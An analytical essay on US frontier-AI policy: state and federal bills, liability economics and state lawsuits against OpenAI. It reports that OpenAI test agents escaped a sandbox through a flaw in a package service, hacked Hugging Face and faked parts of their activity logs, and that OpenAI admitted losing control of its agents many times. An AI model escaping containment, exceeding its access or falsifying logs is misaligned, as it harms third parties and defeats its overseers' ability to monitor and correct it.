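Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in February 2026, offered nearly the same two routes to compliance, with a much bigger reward. Under its safe harbor, a frontier developer would not be liable for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly (PPC Land, 2026). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

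Carelessness alone would not have removed the protection. Because the protection covered only critical harms, victims could have sued a careless developer if a runaway model caused $900 million of damage, but not if it caused $1.1 billion.

OpenAI testified in favour of the bill, arguing mainly that it would help avoid inconsistent state rules. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that developers would get near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. The bill's sponsor, Bill Cunningham, wrote in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief.

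OpenAI reportedly retreated from the shield, and by 2 June its public position had changed. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors", although the word "blanket" leaves room for narrower ones. OpenAI wanted Congress to build on SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, including annual outside audits, and then preempt state laws on the same risks. It also proposed a compulsory evaluation of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline.

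Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised Illinois for adding independent verification. He wrote that a stronger CAISI could shift policy towards "preventing harm before it occurs, rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". This is almost the opposite of what Anthropic argued in 2024. He also warned states against conducting highly technical reviews or making national security decisions, which he thought the federal government should handle.

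Khan mainly objects that an evaluator with no power to refuse is only "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". Liability is supposed to be the backstop, but OpenAI did not specify a standard of care or who could sue, and compensation cannot undo a biological attack. Khan also warned that if Congress cancelled the state laws before CAISI had working tests, there might be no effective law for some years. Anthropic addresses this risk by opposing preemption unless Congress first enacts a regime at least as strong as the one it has proposed.

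### Private oversight in exchange for protection

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, had proposed a different approach that year, in which the government would authorise and supervise private bodies that set safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

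Under the arrangement, developers get a safe harbor if they follow a process-based rule. It is stricter than SB 3444 was, because an outsider has to approve what developers do. The obvious risk is that developers will choose the most lenient certifier, leaving victims unable to sue. Anthropic's 2026 framework addresses the same risk, which it calls "evaluator shopping", by suggesting that agencies rate evaluators and assign some of them at random. It also lets private evaluators do much of the work but rejects any safe harbor in return. Ball later moved to OpenAI.

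### The federal contest

In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump sought to restrain state AI regulation without replacing it with another safety regime. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a legislative proposal to preempt them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt the state laws. A further order in June relied on voluntary checks before release.

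Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that by October the administration had settled on lawsuits as its way of keeping AI safe. Experts doubted that existing American law covers agents that act on their own. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected fights over who would pay. Negligence is mostly state law, so broad federal preemption of state AI rules could also remove the lawsuits the administration wants to rely on, unless Congress expressly preserved them.

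The main House proposal is process-based. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to it from industry, civil society and labour groups.

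The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the frontier provisions and introduced them on 21 July as the FRONTIER Act. According to announcements collected by Capitol Releases, the management-based bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It would still preempt state law, but more narrowly, by setting a single national standard for transparency, auditing and catastrophic-risk reporting.

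That won the endorsement of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, was less satisfied, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows.

Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for developers, a standard close to the reasonable care in SB 1047. Such a duty can work before harm if a regulator enforces it, or afterwards if only victims can sue. The talks stalled in September. That month, in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but saw no quick route to a law. Some senators from both parties preferred an outcome-based approach. They pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants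 Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

On 7 October Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The draft relies on liability after harm and could work without preempting state law. Trahan is also a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, so she evidently does not regard liability after harm and duties before harm as alternatives. Also on 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published what Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* calls a comprehensive framework for catastrophic AI risks.

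After the November elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Trump can still veto either. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January, it will lapse, and its sponsors would probably have to reintroduce it and renegotiate its preemption clause with a Democratic majority.

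## Why do others want duties before harm, and could liability replace them?

Supporters of duties before harm argue mainly that some catastrophes are irreversible and that competition rewards the company that hurries. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, made the first argument in September 2026, when he told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that in national security "you don't wait for an attack" before planning a response. A court can order a company to pay for damaged computers but cannot reverse a pandemic, so the argument is much stronger for biological weapons than for the hypothetical $2 billion cyberattack.

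The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the Harvard lawyer Lawrence Lessig made the second argument in August 2024. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough when companies had "such massive incentives to do otherwise". They called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" because it required no licence and relied on companies to assess their own risks. They also cited Boeing as a warning about self-regulation, which is an awkward example for a bill that relied on self-assessment, although SB 1047 would have added outside auditors. Bengio (2024) defended the bill again a week later in a reply to Fei-Fei Li.

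Under a common duty, a company that delays a launch to run tests no longer loses customers to a rival that skips testing. Senator Scott Wiener's office later said SB 53 created a "level playing field" by turning voluntary commitments into law. Some of the AI company staff who would do the work said it was "feasible and appropriate" to test for severe risks and add reasonable safeguards, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

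In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it. Senator Scott Wiener's office named the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice as sponsors of SB 1047 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists Economic Security California Action and Encode again, but the Secure AI Project replaces the Center for AI Safety's group. The sponsors' reasons differed somewhat, with the Center for AI Safety stressing critical harm and Economic Security California Action wanting to curb the "unchecked power" of large technology companies.

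After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. His claim is strong on reporting, because the bill defined safety incidents to include a model acting on its own without a user's request. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the attack, because it required developers to assess a model before release or other outside use, and these models were still in testing.

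### Licences and safety cases

Some governance researchers want stronger regulation than SB 1047 offered. Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), proposed safety standards, registration and a regulator with enforcement powers, and considered licences for frontier models. Under licensing, a developer needs the regulator's approval to proceed, whereas under SB 1047 the state would have had to go to court to stop it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, but by June 2026 OpenAI wanted a federal evaluator with no power to block a release.

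In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes registration, a milder option. Developers would have to tell the government, in confidence, how large a model is, what data went into it, how they tested it and what risks they know of, but the model would not have to pass any test. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. Registration would work like a licence only in such an emergency, and it would give officials the information they need to design a stricter system.

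A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The aviation and nuclear industries already use them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments for advanced AI into four kinds: the system cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system can be trusted despite its abilities, or credible AI advisers judge it safe.

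The Hugging Face attack shows both the appeal and the weakness of this method. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test of hacking ability for which OpenAI switched off the models' usual safety filters. A safety case for the test would have had to rely on the second argument, that the isolated environment would contain the models. The only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages, and the models found a previously unknown flaw in it. A reviewer might have questioned that service beforehand, or might have missed the flaw as OpenAI did.

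### What the polls asked

Both sides commissioned polls on SB 1047, with very different results. David Binder Research, working for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, found that 77 percent of California voters supported a proposal to make companies test AI models for safety risks. The California Chamber of Commerce's poll found 28 percent in favour of the bill and 46 percent against. In its question, the Chamber told respondents that the bill would create a new regulatory agency and could lead to fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups that disobeyed "state bureaucrats".

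The first question mentioned only a benefit, while the second mentioned only costs and was misleading about who would pay them, since the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In late August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked Californians about a law requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Seventy percent were in favour and 13 percent against. That wording was closer to the bill, but it combined a duty before harm with liability afterwards, so a legislator cannot tell from the answers whether people wanted the duty, the liability or both.

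### Four tests for liability

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gave the standard account of when lawsuits can replace regulation. He compared the two by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who know their models better than officials do, as Anthropic argued in 2024. But the threat of damages influences developers only through what they expect to happen, and they can be badly wrong about that. In the Hugging Face case, for example, OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim.

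The second test is much less favourable. Suppose a frontier developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a precaution costing $200 million a year would cut that to 0.5 percent. The precaution would reduce expected harm by 0.5 percent of $100 billion, or $500 million a year, which is well above its cost. But if the firm can pay only $10 billion before it goes bankrupt, the precaution would reduce its own expected losses by only $50 million a year, so a firm that cares only about its own money will not take it.

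The firm would break even on the precaution only if it could lose $40 billion, and even that assumes that victims always sue and win. If a firm had enough money to pay for the whole disaster but only a 30 percent chance of being held liable, the precaution would save it $150 million, which is still less than the precaution costs, so it would decline. A careful developer might buy the precaution anyway, to protect its reputation or because its staff do not want to cause a disaster, but liability would not be its reason for doing so.

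Liability is also cheaper to administer, because most dangerous conduct never leads to a trial. Shavell (2012) showed in a simplified model that negligence liability is cheaper to enforce than regulation because courts examine conduct only after harm. Having fewer cases also lets courts examine each one more closely. This advantage matters less for frontier AI, where a regulator would have only a handful of companies to inspect.

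Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), found that neither liability nor regulation was necessarily better and that using both was generally best. Regulators lack perfect information, while companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay. By these criteria, liability is a good supplement to duties before harm but a poor replacement when the possible damage exceeds what a developer owns.

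### Could a better liability system close the gap?

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised SB 3444, thinks much of this gap can be closed. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed strict liability for the dangers specific to advanced AI, punitive damages in smaller related cases, and compulsory insurance.

Strict liability makes it harder for a company to escape paying but does nothing about bankruptcy, so the firm in the example would still save only $50 million. Weil's proposed punitive damages are meant to address that problem. Courts would add them when a smaller accident revealed the risk of a disaster too large for anyone to pay for, so that the company would pay for the larger risk while it still had the money.

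Suppose the same weakness gives the firm a 10 percent yearly chance of a $100 million accident, and the precaution halves that chance. Ordinary damages raise the firm's expected saving from $50 million to $55 million. If the court added $2.9 billion in punitive damages for each accident, the saving would reach $200 million, and the firm could afford the award. But $2.9 billion is 29 times the ordinary damages, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court held that few awards far above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. The method also fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

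Compulsory insurance could cover damages that the developer cannot pay. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, treats it as one possible solution to the "judgment-proof problem", economists' term for defendants too poor to pay. If an insurer covering the whole $100 billion could check whether the firm had taken the precaution, it could cut the premium by $500 million in return, and the firm would willingly spend the $200 million. If the insurer could not check, the premium would be the same with or without the precaution, and the firm would lose even its $50 million incentive.

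A working insurance scheme would therefore need private insurers, instead of officials, to carry out inspections before harm occurs. It would also need insurers willing to sell very large policies. The American nuclear industry's pooled cover is only about $16 billion per accident.

None of these proposals removes the need to prove causation. Causation was easy to prove in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible. If terrorists used several chatbots and a textbook to make a pathogen, their victims would have to show which model had helped and that the attack would not have happened without it. The evidence may be in private chat logs, or may not exist if the terrorists ran an open model on their own computers.

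The developer would also blame the terrorists, who are unlikely to have much money. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2004) analyses a similar problem and finds that when consumers cannot pay for the harm they do, it can be efficient to make the manufacturer pay the rest. That rule would give developers a reason to prevent misuse of the models they still control.

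Current law already creates some of these incentives. In RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey concluded that developers face substantial liability if they do not take adequate precautions, especially if they fall short of the industry's leading safety practices. They also found that it is very uncertain how courts would apply the law, which varies by state. Published safety frameworks could reduce that uncertainty by giving courts a record of what careful companies do.

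### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman under existing law on 1 June 2026. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists negligence and strict liability among the claims. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation of its consumer protection law, plus damages and court orders.

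Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and coached people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also blame the company for its rogue agents. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them.

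These suits rely mainly on consumer protection law, which is easier to use than negligence because a state can act against deception without proving each victim's loss. That law covers false promises about safety testing, but it is less useful against a company that is reckless without deceiving consumers.

The remedies sought from OpenAI are close to regulation. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some states want to restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. None of the three state frontier laws requires anything so strict. A judge who granted this request would have to decide what counts as demonstrating alignment, and the rule would bind only OpenAI.

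California's lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November went further into safety practices. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to order changes at the company and take the profits from its allegedly risky practices. He argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance because it puts infrastructure and the public at risk. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

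The nuisance claim could let a court act before a catastrophe, though the case came only after a successful attack. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major lab had identified. If that is true, it is a reason for a rule that covers the whole industry.

### Do management plans work?

Most process-based rules for frontier AI are management-based, so other industries' experience with such rules is relevant. Coglianese and Lazer use case studies to explain that these rules are useful when companies differ too much for one method to suit them all and the government cannot easily measure the result. Case studies cannot show how much the rules reduce risk.

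In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear tried to measure whether requiring factories to plan reduces pollution. Fourteen American states had required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce it, usually without requiring them to carry out the plans. She used several years of data on just over 31,000 factories to compare those in the fourteen states with those elsewhere. The planning rules were associated with a fall of roughly 30 percent in reported toxic releases, but the effect faded after about six years.

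This is encouraging evidence that making a company look for problems can lead it to fix some of them. The study was not a randomised experiment, but Bennear could compare the same plants before and after the rules. The larger difficulty is applying the result to AI. Factories reported the weight of their releases every year, often found that waste was costing them money, and could copy known methods of reducing it. Nobody can count the catastrophes a frontier developer avoids, and the developer may find that its safest choice is to delay its most profitable model.

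Coglianese and Crum nevertheless argue in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025) that management-based regulation suits AI because the technology is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. They compare it to a leash, which allows movement but works only while somebody holds it. Their case is mainly conceptual, and a law that relies on companies' own plans can lack the oversight this approach needs.

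### SB 53's first year

SB 53's incident reporting missed the best-known incident of its first year. According to Mission Local, about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and some faked parts of their activity logs. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law requires reports of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and of dangerous deception by a model, except in tests designed to elicit it.

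Whether that exception applies is debatable, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But under the state's reading, a developer can lose control of its models, have them break into another company and not have to report it to California. The public learned of the attack from Hugging Face and OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then investigated with OpenAI's permission, but they covered only 18 days and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards.

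It is also hard to tell whether developers follow their published frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this. It said the safeguards were needed only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Companies have a reason to write their frameworks vaguely if the law holds them to what they write.

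Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The state was still seeking information from OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). When Bonta sued in November, he cited California's unfair competition and nuisance laws on the first page of the complaint, not SB 53.

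*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for later policy. By that standard, the law does not have to reduce risk immediately, but officials do have to learn about serious incidents through it. The study recommends ensuring that enough of that information reaches the government. Companies have also remained free to weaken their plans. A Future of Life Institute assessment cited by KQED found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels.

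Accurate disclosure can still mislead readers. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but put the speed-up below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly twofold" would have been a more informative description. A ban on false statements would probably not cover the public report's wording, because 1.97 is below two.

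The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. Outsiders cannot fully check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative because, it said, the evidence could help other developers go faster. The review improved public knowledge of Anthropic's progress, but it contains no evidence that SB 53 had made the models safer.
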